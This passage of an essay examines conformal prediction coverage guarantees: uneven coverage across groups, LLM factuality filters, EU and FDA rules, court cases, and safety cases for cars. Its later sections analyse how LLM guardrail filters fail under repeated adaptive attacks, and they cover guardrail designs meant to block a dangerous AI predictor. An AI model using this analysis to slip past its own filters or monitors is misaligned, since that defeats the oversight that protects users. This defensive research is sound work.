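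Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested this filter on short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They allowed up to three false claims per biography, because a stricter rule would have deleted too much. They grouped the people by how many views their pages received in one month. The filter's error rate varied with the subject's popularity, and its answers were substantially less reliable for people who probably appeared less often in the model's training data. Someone asking about an obscure chemist would have seen the same guarantee as someone asking about a film star, but with less reason to trust it.

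Cherian and colleagues corrected this by letting the threshold depend on the subject. The new filter met its target at every level of popularity by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. As with the heart survey, the harder group got the promised coverage, but its answers were less informative.

They also tried keeping most of each answer and changing the stated level instead. In one example, a user asks how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90 percent guarantee requires deleting almost the entire answer, but nearly all of it can stay if the stated level drops to 63 percent. On a set of medical questions, the stated levels ranged from 50 to 85 percent and closely matched how often the answers were correct. An accurate 63 percent is surely more useful to the person asking than a 90 percent that leaves almost nothing to read, but it is still a rate for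 the group of answers with about the same stated level.

These tests used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so the error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Other language models did most of the fact-checking, so the guarantee depends on how accurate their judgments are. But the unevenness doesn't depend on a particular model, because it comes from applying the same threshold to easy and hard questions.

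Later work has found the same pattern. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), a filter calibrated jointly on questions about inventions and landmarks met its target overall but not within each topic. The method in Ye, Pan and Li's *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) generates many answers and keeps a set meant to include at least one correct answer. On simulated questions with a 90 percent coverage target, a single threshold gave too little coverage for hard questions and too much for easy ones. Varying the threshold with difficulty kept coverage close to 90 percent throughout. Ye, Pan and Li report similar results on real reasoning and question-answering tests.

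### How reliable the measured gaps are

Researchers usually estimate a group's coverage by calculating the share of its prediction sets that contained the true answer. This works well for the 88,000 people in the heart survey's test data, but an estimate from 30 or 40 people can easily be off by five percentage points or more. The problem is worse when comparing many small groups, because the highest and lowest rates tend to be the ones most distorted by chance.

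In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) predicted the answers of 4,591 Americans to a question about the effects of AI, with a 90 percent coverage level, and compared 12 groups formed by race and education. They split the data at random 100 times, and the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups within a split averaged 13.5 points. But when they averaged each group's coverage rate over all 100 splits, the rates ranged only from 86.7 to 92.3 percent, a gap of 5.6 points.

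Most of the larger figure is probably noise. The smallest groups had only 30 to 50 people in each test, and by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce an average gap of more than ten points even if every group's true rate were 90 percent. The smaller gap is also uncertain. Black college graduates had the lowest rate, 86.7 percent, but all 100 splits reused the same 151 of them. That rate has a standard error of nearly three points, so the true rate could well be 90 percent.

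Rafe and Das also found that separate calibration increased the average gap to 14.7 points, and they conclude that it does not dependably make coverage fairer. Their warning is reasonable for groups with only a few dozen calibration cases. But separate calibration raised coverage for Black college graduates to 92.5 percent while adding about 0.4 answers per set, and the heart survey shows that it works well with enough data.

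Counting also requires someone to choose the groups. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, propose training a second model to predict, from a patient's features, whether his set contains the true answer. If this model beats a constant forecast of 90 percent on patients it hasn't seen, coverage must depend on the features, and the size of the improvement measures how uneven coverage is. For the invented hospital, forecasting the coverage rate for each combination of sex and age instead of 90 percent for everyone lowered the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.077. The difference, 0.013, is the average squared distance between those rates and 90 percent, so the typical distance is about 11 percentage points.

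This method can find patterns that nobody thought to look for. But the second model may miss some patterns, so apart from sampling error, the method gives only a lower bound on how uneven coverage is. A hospital that finds no improvement may still have uneven coverage.

Even a perfect second model would give only the rate for people with the same recorded features. Each person over 60 in the heart survey received only one set, so we can't tell from the 82 percent whether their individual chances of a correct set were all alike or very different. The reoffending data have the same limitation.

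Language models are a partial exception, because a researcher can ask the same question a thousand times and count how often the filtered answer is correct. But this works only for questions whose answers she can check, which may not include the user's question.

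## Whether group figures satisfy regulators and courts

A hospital that finds its prediction sets contain the right answer for only 82 percent of patients over 60 has to decide whom to tell. Regulators increasingly want the maker of such a system to report how well it works for different groups. Courts have heard from people who object to being judged by a group's figures at all, and have responded with warnings, limits and rights to an explanation. Neither the court rulings nor the relevant parts of the EU's AI Act mention coverage guarantees, so readers have to infer what the rulings and the Act mean for a 90 percent prediction set from rules about accuracy and explanation.

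### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring or hiring. Others are part of products that already need outside safety approval, including many medical devices. A high-risk system must have "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the company that puts it on the market must state that level in the instructions for use.

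The current wording on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a system's instructions to include, "when appropriate", its "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends it to be used. According to the Commission's *Annex IV* page, the provider's technical documentation must cover both the overall expected accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons". The documentation requirement does not include the words "when appropriate".

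So the Act requires an overall figure and usually some group figures. But the instructions go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the documentation is for whoever checks compliance. Neither provision gives a patient the right to see the rate for people like him.

The Act doesn't define an appropriate level of accuracy either. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found no adopted standard, official guideline or court ruling that does. Their opening example is a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8 percent accurate. A program that never detected melanoma could score about the same. A European standard on accuracy is being prepared, but they expect it to explain how to choose and document measures, and to let providers and enforcement agencies decide what level is acceptable. They also leave open whether every relevant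 group has to reach that level. A provider could therefore disclose a coverage rate of 82 percent for people over 60 and still argue that its system is accurate enough to sell.

The reporting duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. These are the current dates:

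| Duty or right | Systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 |
| Reporting performance by group (Article 13 and Annex IV) | Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Reporting performance by group (Article 13 and Annex IV) | Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when the reporting duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design doesn't change. The duties for medical devices could also shrink. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's chart *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Commission still has to specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit for regulated products. The Omnibus allows this where existing product law protects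 people equally well.

### What a provider can truthfully report about "specific persons"

"Specific persons" could literally mean that a provider should state how accurate its system is for one named individual. This is occasionally possible. For example, a wearable alarm that predicts epileptic seizures makes a prediction for the same patient every night, so after 300 nights its accuracy for her is known fairly well. This is still an average over nights, and it may be too high for nights when she has forgotten her medication.

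A diagnostic system usually makes one prediction about each patient's illness, so the provider has no such rate to report. The Act doesn't demand the impossible here, because it refers to persons *or* groups. The phrase probably means people with particular characteristics, such as children. For the invented hospital with 1,000 patients, a truthful entry might be:

> The prediction sets have a coverage level of 90 percent and were tested on 1,000 patients at one hospital. They contained the true answer for 94 percent of women, 86 percent of men, 93 percent of people under 60 and 82 percent of people over 60. For men over 60, the rate was 64 percent (96 of 150, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 56 to 71 percent). The test included only 30 men over 60 with diabetes, too few for a useful separate rate. No rate is available for any individual patient.

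The entry should also give the usual size of the sets and the coverage rate for sets with one answer.

The most useful figure in the entry is the one for men over 60, but the Act doesn't clearly require it, because a provider that reported coverage separately by sex and by age could say that it had reported on groups of persons. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe how this gap can arise unintentionally. Developers often choose test cases so that each characteristic has the right share, such as the right proportions of women and of black patients. With several characteristics and limited data, the combinations may still be badly represented, in which case the test provides little information about black women.

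Some groups are also hard to count because the hospital doesn't record who belongs to them. A provider can't report coverage by ethnicity without data on ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects strictly. The AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union has now extended that permission to deployers, so a hospital may be able to check the groups the provider left out.

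The provider should not write "there is a 90 percent probability that this patient's diagnosis is in the set". Article 13 requires correct and clear information, and the Act's preamble urges providers to avoid misleading statements. If the provider knows that coverage is 64 percent for men over 60, the sentence is misleading for men in that group. The instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy. For a conformal method, an obvious one is that the hospital's patients may differ from those in the calibration set.

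Official advice on uncertainty is still fairly general. In a non-binding guide on accuracy, AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends that providers document a model's uncertainty and suggests that a system could show how certain it is of each result as a percentage. Even a well-calibrated percentage is still a group figure. AESIA's companion guide on robustness lists techniques for measuring uncertainty, including several ways to calibrate a model's probabilities, but not conformal prediction. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues do mention conformal prediction, as one way to estimate how uncertain a performance measurement is.

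In one of AESIA's examples, a police system sorts crime reports into true and false, and its provider measures accuracy by the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen report of one kind above a randomly chosen report of the other. A high value would be good evidence that the system is useful, but it doesn't measure how often reports marked false are actually true, which is what someone whose true report was marked false needs to know.

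### Pulse oximeters and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to deal with the same problem in a much simpler device. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen saturation of the blood from the light that passes through. Its accuracy can be checked against a blood sample from an artery. In its 2013 guidance, the FDA judged accuracy by the root mean square error over all the readings in a test:

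√( average of (reading − true saturation)² ).

For most finger devices, this had to be no more than 3 percentage points. The test could involve as few as ten healthy volunteers, two of whom had to have dark skin.

Suppose each volunteer contributes equally many readings, and the error is 2 points for the eight people with lighter skin. The device then passes as long as the error for the other two, e, satisfies

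0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × e² ≤ 3²,

which allows e to be as large as 5.4 points. As with coverage, a small group can have very poor results without affecting the verdict. The formula also ignores the direction of errors, although a reading that is too high is more dangerous because it can hide a lack of oxygen.

In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published hospital data on such errors in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*. They looked at readings between 92 and 96 percent, which would normally reassure a doctor, and counted how often the blood sample showed a true saturation below 88 percent:

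| | Reassuring readings | True saturation below 88 percent | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 2,778 | 99 | 3.6 percent |
| Black patients | 749 | 88 | 11.7 percent |
| Both | 3,527 | 187 | 5.3 percent |

The combined figure of 5.3 percent is correct, but it is less than half the risk for black patients, because almost four-fifths of the readings came from white patients.

A nurse who sees a reading of 94 percent for a black patient should use the 11.7 percent figure if she has nothing better. But the error comes mainly from how skin pigment absorbs light, and race is only a rough guide to that. Some of the black patients in the study must have had lighter skin than others, and the readings were presumably more reliable for them. In January 2025 the FDA proposed new tests in which the maker would directly assess the skin tone of at least 150 people. Grouping people by skin tone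 seems better than grouping them by race, because it follows the cause of the error. People with the same skin tone still differ, for example in how well blood flows to their fingers.

In the same month, the FDA published draft advice on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that makers analyse performance in subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race and disease severity, and report results with confidence intervals. It also includes an example model card, which is a short summary of a model for its users.

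A confidence interval for women's results doesn't show whether the device's prediction is less certain for one woman's scan than for another's. A maker that used prediction sets to show this difference would still have to report the sets' coverage for groups.

The advice isn't binding, and the FDA marked the draft as not for implementation. The FDA has since put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for lower-priority topics. Makers of AI devices therefore have a clear indication of what the agency would like to see, but no rule requires every group to reach a given level.

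### The warning in *State v. Loomis*

The objection to group figures is strongest when judges use them in deciding whether to send someone to prison. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a defendant with other offenders. The scores put Loomis at high risk, and the judge referred to them when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

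Loomis argued that this violated his right to an individualized sentence, because COMPAS describes groups. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016, noting that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating them as the deciding factor. A judge may consider the scores when asking, for example, whether an offender could safely be supervised outside prison, but must give independent reasons for the sentence.

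The court also required every sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores to include a written warning that the scores can identify "groups of high-risk offenders", but "not a particular high-risk individual". The warning must also state that the maker keeps the scoring method secret, that some studies suggest the program may rate a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

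The sentence about groups is correct if it means that COMPAS can't measure a person's own tendency to reoffend. The score is still relevant to an individual, though some critics concluded otherwise in the dispute over violence risk scores. The warning's main weakness is that it includes no rates. A judge learns that the score comes from group data, but not how many people with that score reoffended or whether that rate differed for people of the defendant's age. If someone had collected the data, a more useful warning would be "Of 200 people in Wisconsin with this score, 90 reoffended within three years."

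Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court allowed the use of sex because men and women reoffend at different rates, and a tool that ignored the difference would be less accurate. The same judgment warned against confusing a class with a person. These positions are compatible, but the first shows that "individualized" treatment in court can include using the rate for a more specific group. Deciding which characteristics a court may use in this way involves fairness as well as accuracy.

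### Credit scores in the EU Court of Justice

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. This right has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person can generally ask for a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the decision.

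In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could lack legal protection, since the lender might not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency could say that it hadn't decided anything.

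The Court recognised that scoring is a form of group prediction, based on the assumption that a person will behave like others with comparable characteristics. It didn't find this assumption false or forbid its use. The ruling depended on how much influence the score had, and a more accurate score wouldn't have changed it. A bank that automatically rejected everyone whose prediction set contained only "will default" would probably come under the same rule, whether the coverage level was 90 or 99 percent.

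In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, the Court considered what the agency has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complicated formula doesn't meet this requirement, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, an authority or court has to weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

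Suppose a customer scores 58 and the company requires 60. The agency explains that she would have scored 66 without one unpaid bill. Unlike any coverage rate, this explanation is specific to her, and she can act on it, for instance by having the record corrected if she did pay the bill. But she still doesn't know how reliable the score is. The explanation would be the same whether 40 percent or 4 percent of people who score 58 fail to pay.

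The AI Act's right to an explanation has the same limitation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on a system listed in Annex III if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article doesn't mention error rates for the person or for any group. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, a person might have a good case for asking how often the system is wrong about people like them, but the wording leaves this unclear.

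Article 86 is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR in that it also covers decisions in which a human takes part. But it doesn't cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, so a patient generally can't use it to ask about a diagnosis from a medical device. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In an opinion piece on the Act, AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect because the GDPR has an equivalent.

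It is also uncertain whether Article 86 currently applies. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which covers Article 86. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, and the Omnibus exempts many systems already in use by then. A lender could therefore argue that it doesn't yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, although it would still have its duties under the GDPR.

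### Individual treatment

One argument for group figures is that anyone with the records can check them. If a provider reports that its prediction sets contained the true outcome for 246 of 300 patients over 60, an auditor can recount, but nobody can check a claim that one patient's chance was 82 percent. Group figures also help officials treat like cases alike, since two defendants with the same recorded data get the same score, while two judges may well give them different sentences.

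A judge who considers the individual defendant still relies on generalisations. If she is lenient because the defendant has found a steady job, she relies on a belief about how people with steady jobs behave, and she may never have seen figures for that group. Careful individual treatment can therefore amount to using a different reference class with worse data.

The best argument against relying on group figures alone is that the person may know something important that isn't in the model. A borrower who missed three payments because he was in a coma has the same payment record as one who refused to pay, but treating the two alike would be absurd. The Wisconsin court cited guidance for prison staff that expects them to disagree with a risk score in about 10 percent of cases because of circumstances the tool doesn't account for. A coverage rate can't replace attention to such circumstances,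 even if it is accurate for every group on record.

An institution can partly check whether such exceptions make decisions more accurate by counting outcomes. Suppose a bank's staff overrule the score and approve 200 people whom it would have rejected. If 180 of them repay, compared with the 120 that the score predicted, the staff are probably noticing something that the score misses. If only 120 repay, their judgment has not improved accuracy. The bank can't make the same check for people whom its staff reject. The result is also still a group rate, for the people whom the staff decided to trust.

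Some people would want a hearing even if it made no difference to accuracy. They think a person who stands to lose his freedom or his home is entitled to have someone listen to him and answer his objections. Better statistics can't meet this reasonable demand, but that is no reason to withhold them. A lender can explain the unpaid bill, let the customer dispute it, and tell her how many people with her score failed to pay. A hospital can tell a man over 60 that the sets were right for 96 of 150 men his age, then ask whether his record leaves out anything about his symptoms.

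## Whether average coverage can support a safety claim about one decision

A hospital can show a patient its coverage rates and then listen to what he says about his symptoms, but a self-driving car approaching a crossing can't consult anyone, so its maker has to show in advance that it is safe enough. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies do this with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that uses structured argument and evidence to show that a system is "safe enough in a given operational context". According to AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, it needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two.

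Some safety cases are meant to show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Others, as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) explains, are meant to show that the probability of failure is below a numerical target. A coverage level can help support the second kind of claim. For a car, the prediction set is the area where a pedestrian might walk, and the claim might be that the car keeps its distance in 95 percent of crossings. For a chatbot, the claim might be that a filter misses at most 10 percent of harmful requests.

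### A car at a crossing

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) works through this kind of claim in a driving simulator. Four pedestrians cross an intersection at random speeds towards random destinations. A neural network predicts their paths twice a second, and the car must stay at least a set distance from all of them.

The researchers recorded 2,600 runs of pedestrian movement. They trained the network on 1,000, calibrated on 1,500 and kept 100 for testing. The score was the largest gap between any pedestrian's predicted and actual position. They wanted at most a 5 percent chance of a miss anywhere in a run of 30 steps, or 15 seconds, so they allowed each step a miss rate of 0.05/30, or 1 in 600. The threshold for a step is then the score in position

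⌈(1 − 1/600) × 1,501⌉ = 1,499,

which is the second-largest of the 1,500 errors. The car draws a circle of that radius around each predicted position and plans a path that keeps the required distance from every circle. If the pedestrians stay inside their circles, the car keeps its distance from them. The theorem therefore gives at least a 95 percent chance of a safe run, provided that the planner always finds such a path and that the car doesn't change how the pedestrians walk.

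In the test, the car came too close in one of the 100 runs. If the true failure rate were 5 percent, 100 runs would produce one or no failures only about 4 percent of the time, so the test supports the claim for this simulator.

However, the test didn't quite meet the theorem's conditions. The researchers used the smallest of the thresholds they had calculated for different moments, and they let the planner relax the distance rule so that it could always find a path. They also ran the car for 30 seconds, although they had set the thresholds for only 15 because they had too few calibration runs. An engineer who cited only the theorem in a safety case would be claiming more than it proves about this car.

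### Steps, runs and deployments

Lindemann and colleagues got from single steps to a whole run by adding up the miss rates. For T steps with miss rates α₁ to α_T,

P(at least one miss) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T.

In a deployment of ten thousand decisions, 99.9 percent coverage means ten expected misses, even if misses tend to occur together. If the misses are independent, the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. If they cluster, a period without any is more likely, but there will be many on a bad day.

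For the car, a guarantee of 95 percent can refer to very different things:

| What is free of misses with 95 percent probability | Allowed miss rate per step | Minimum number of calibration runs |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 in 20 | 19 |
| One run of 30 steps | 1 in 600 | 599 |
| A deployment of 10,000 runs | 1 in 6 million | 5,999,999 |

A company that stopped at the second row could expect up to 500 runs with a miss in a deployment of 10,000.

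The last column comes from the position of the threshold. With n calibration cases, ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ can't be larger than n, which means that

n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A miss rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999 calibration cases. With fewer, a self-driving car would have to allow for a pedestrian being anywhere, and no path would be safe. With exactly 999,999, the threshold is the largest calibration score, and the Beta formula for a single calibration set gives a 37 percent chance that the actual miss rate is above one in a million. It takes about 3 million cases to be 95 percent sure that the actual rate is no higher than that.

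Engineers can avoid adding up steps by testing whole runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses one score per run, based on how close the system came to failure. If k of N runs fail, the stated failure rate for the next run is

(k + 1) / (N + 1).

For the car, which failed once in 100 runs, this is 2/101, or about 2 percent. On average over repeated tests, this figure is no lower than the true failure rate, but one lucky test can make it too low. It is also a rate per run, so a 2 percent rate means 200 expected failures in 10,000 runs.

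Aviation has the same shortage of tests. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), one type of aircraft might make up to a billion flights, but flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand. The paper suggests that certification needs to justify confidence only in, say, the first six months, when few of the aircraft are flying. Those months then provide evidence for the next six. The early confidence comes from checks on how the software was built as well as from test flights.

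This approach suits a product that stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. A company that replaces its model every few months would lose most of its evidence each time.

### Predicting beyond the largest error

Flood engineers often have to plan for events rarer than any in their records. Pasche and colleagues forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, usually with ten years of calibration data. That is about 3,650 days, so ordinary conformal prediction can't guarantee a miss rate below about one day in ten years.

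Their method fits a curve to the largest scores and extends it beyond the data. For scores S above a high value u, the curve is

P(S > s) ≈ P(S > u) × (1 + ξ(s − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ describes how widely the largest scores are spread and ξ how slowly the probability of still larger ones falls. The curve is uncertain, so they set the threshold at the cautious end of a confidence interval.

The simulations used 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and targeted miss rates as low as 1 in 100,000. The most cautious version almost always reached the target, but it fell slightly short at the strictest level with a realistic forecasting model and the largest calibration set. With 1,000 cases, the curve depends on only 50 scores, and at the strictest level the calculation had numerical problems in up to 85 percent of attempts.

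This improves on a prediction set that contains everything. But the method assumes that errors larger than any yet seen will follow the fitted curve, whereas ordinary conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The future also has to resemble the past. Pasche and colleagues left out the river data after 1999 because the flow had changed too much.

Extreme-value methods were less successful at forecasting recessions. *Reaching the Tail* (Aadithiyan, 2026) found 67.8 percent coverage for forecasts six months ahead, short of the 90 percent target, and these methods did not close the gap. Choosing calibration data with a wider spread of scores raised coverage to 81.4 percent. That spread explained up to 85 percent of the variation in coverage between calibration sets, while the number of rare events explained 2 percent. A forecaster therefore needs past errors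 as large as future ones, and she can't be sure in advance that she has them.

### When the dangerous case is different

A dangerous situation may be too rare to affect the coverage rate much. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars at one crossing in 2,000. A self-driving car's predictions could be wrong every time this happens and still have 99.95 percent coverage.

Changes in conditions after calibration can also invalidate a guarantee. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms as examples. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) adds a fallback controller for unfamiliar conditions. This is sensible, but the system has to detect that conditions are unfamiliar, and a street with a child standing between parked cars might look ordinary until she moves.

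Some people will search for inputs that make a system fail. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, used a language model as a filter and looked for prompts that would keep its miss rate below a limit of 10, 20 or 30 percent. Their certificate holds with 90 percent confidence and covers the miss rate among attacks, so a large number of harmless requests can't hide a poor result. Every filter they certified stayed within its limit on new test data.

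But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 88 percent of the time. Jawad and colleagues ran a test that allowed up to 100 attempts per attack. Two filters without a certificate missed about 80 percent of attacks, while one certified at 10 percent missed no more than 7 percent. That is encouraging, although the certified filter also blocked 42 percent of harmless inputs in the ordinary test. Jawad and colleagues don't extend the certificate to repeated attempts, because attackers who adapt to the filter no longer produce cases like those in the calibration set.

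A system can also change its own cases by acting on its predictions. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car. When they calibrated only once, the coverage of the predicted paths fell from the intended 90 percent to nearly zero. Recalibrating after each change to the car's plan also failed at first, because each new threshold led to a new plan and so to new behaviour by the pedestrian. (A miss here meant that the pedestrian left the predicted area, not that the car hit anyone.)

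They restored coverage by widening the predicted area before each change of plan. The extra margin is

β × (the size of the change in the plan),

where β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift in response. This is a good solution if β is known and the first plan is safe. With real pedestrians, someone would have to estimate β, and the guarantee would fail if the estimate were too low. Some other methods keep adjusting the threshold as results come in, but *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one of them guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. This is little comfort to a pedestrian who meets the car on its first day.

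### One layer among several

The best argument for using coverage in a safety case is that a reviewer can test it, whereas the alternative is often an expert's confidence that a car is very unlikely to hit anyone. If an engineer writes that the car will keep its distance in 95 percent of runs, provided that pedestrians do not react to it, the reviewer can repeat the runs and check whether pedestrians react to cars. Because earlier researchers had stated this assumption openly, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues could show how badly coverage fails when it is false.

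A developer also cannot always promise a perfect filter instead of an average rate. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a language model that can produce any text. It proves that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, so a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

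Jawad and colleagues recommend their filter as one layer of protection among several. If the filter misses 10 percent of attacks and a second check misses 10 percent of those, only 1 percent get past both. But if the same unusual attacks defeat both checks, the combined miss rate could be as high as 10 percent. The developer therefore has to test the second check on attacks that the first one missed, and there are few of those if the first check is good.

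The main objection is that coverage may be worst in a rare catastrophe. The Alzheimer's audit, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, predicts shortfalls like the ones it found wherever people apply an average guarantee to a population with known high-risk groups. A developer who has seen a situation only twice in 10,000 runs has almost no way to show that the objection is wrong in her case. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* favours the method and matches types of AI risk with conformal remedies, but it offers none for misaligned objectives or security.

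This objection seems decisive against a safety case that relies only on average coverage to show that one decision won't be catastrophic. It is much weaker when failures are tolerable and frequent enough to count, such as a warehouse robot bumping into boxes, because the company can check the failure rate in every common situation and correct the robot when the rate rises.

### Bounds for one situation

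A more ambitious approach is to estimate the risk of each action in its own context. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose that a system keep a list of theories about the world, weight them by how well they fit the data, and ask how much harm the plausible ones predict. Suppose three theories started with equal weight and now look like this:

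| Theory | Weight after seeing the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 percent | 0.1 percent |
| B | 25 percent | 2 percent |
| C | 5 percent | 40 percent |

The weighted average chance of harm is about 2.6 percent. The proposed bound is the highest chance of harm predicted by any plausible theory. A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a share s of the combined weight of itself and every likelier theory. For the bound to hold with probability 1 − δ, s must be smaller than δ times the starting weight of the true theory. If δ is 5 percent and the starting weight is one third, s must be below 1.7 percent. Theory C therefore counts as plausible, and its prediction of 40 percent is the bound.

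With probability 1 − δ, this bound holds for every context and at every time, whereas a coverage level is an average over situations. The bound could support a car's decision about the crossing ahead, but only if the true theory, or an equivalent one, is on the list from the start.

The bound can also be far too cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a simple game with ten possible actions, in which too large a reward causes an explosion and ends the game. With 1,024 candidate theories, 95 percent confidence requires s below about 1 in 20,000. When s was close to zero, the system rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. Explosions were frequent when s was close to one, and at values in between the system did about as well as one that used the weighted average. The researchers did not resolve how to limit this caution or how to calculate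 the weights for realistic problems.

The programme was still largely theoretical in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe an AI that would estimate the harm from proposed actions so that a guardrail could block the dangerous ones. They prove a bound on a different risk, that training produces a predictor which is dangerous even behind the guardrail:

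P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that both are small, but the theorem doesn't give their values. The design also lacks a finished method for preparing the training data.

The bound covers harmful goals that the predictor might acquire by accident, but not misuse, questions designed to mislead the predictor, or errors caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, and that conclusion may be wrong. If nothing in the data suggests that children run out from between parked cars, even an ideal reasoner could underestimate the risk.
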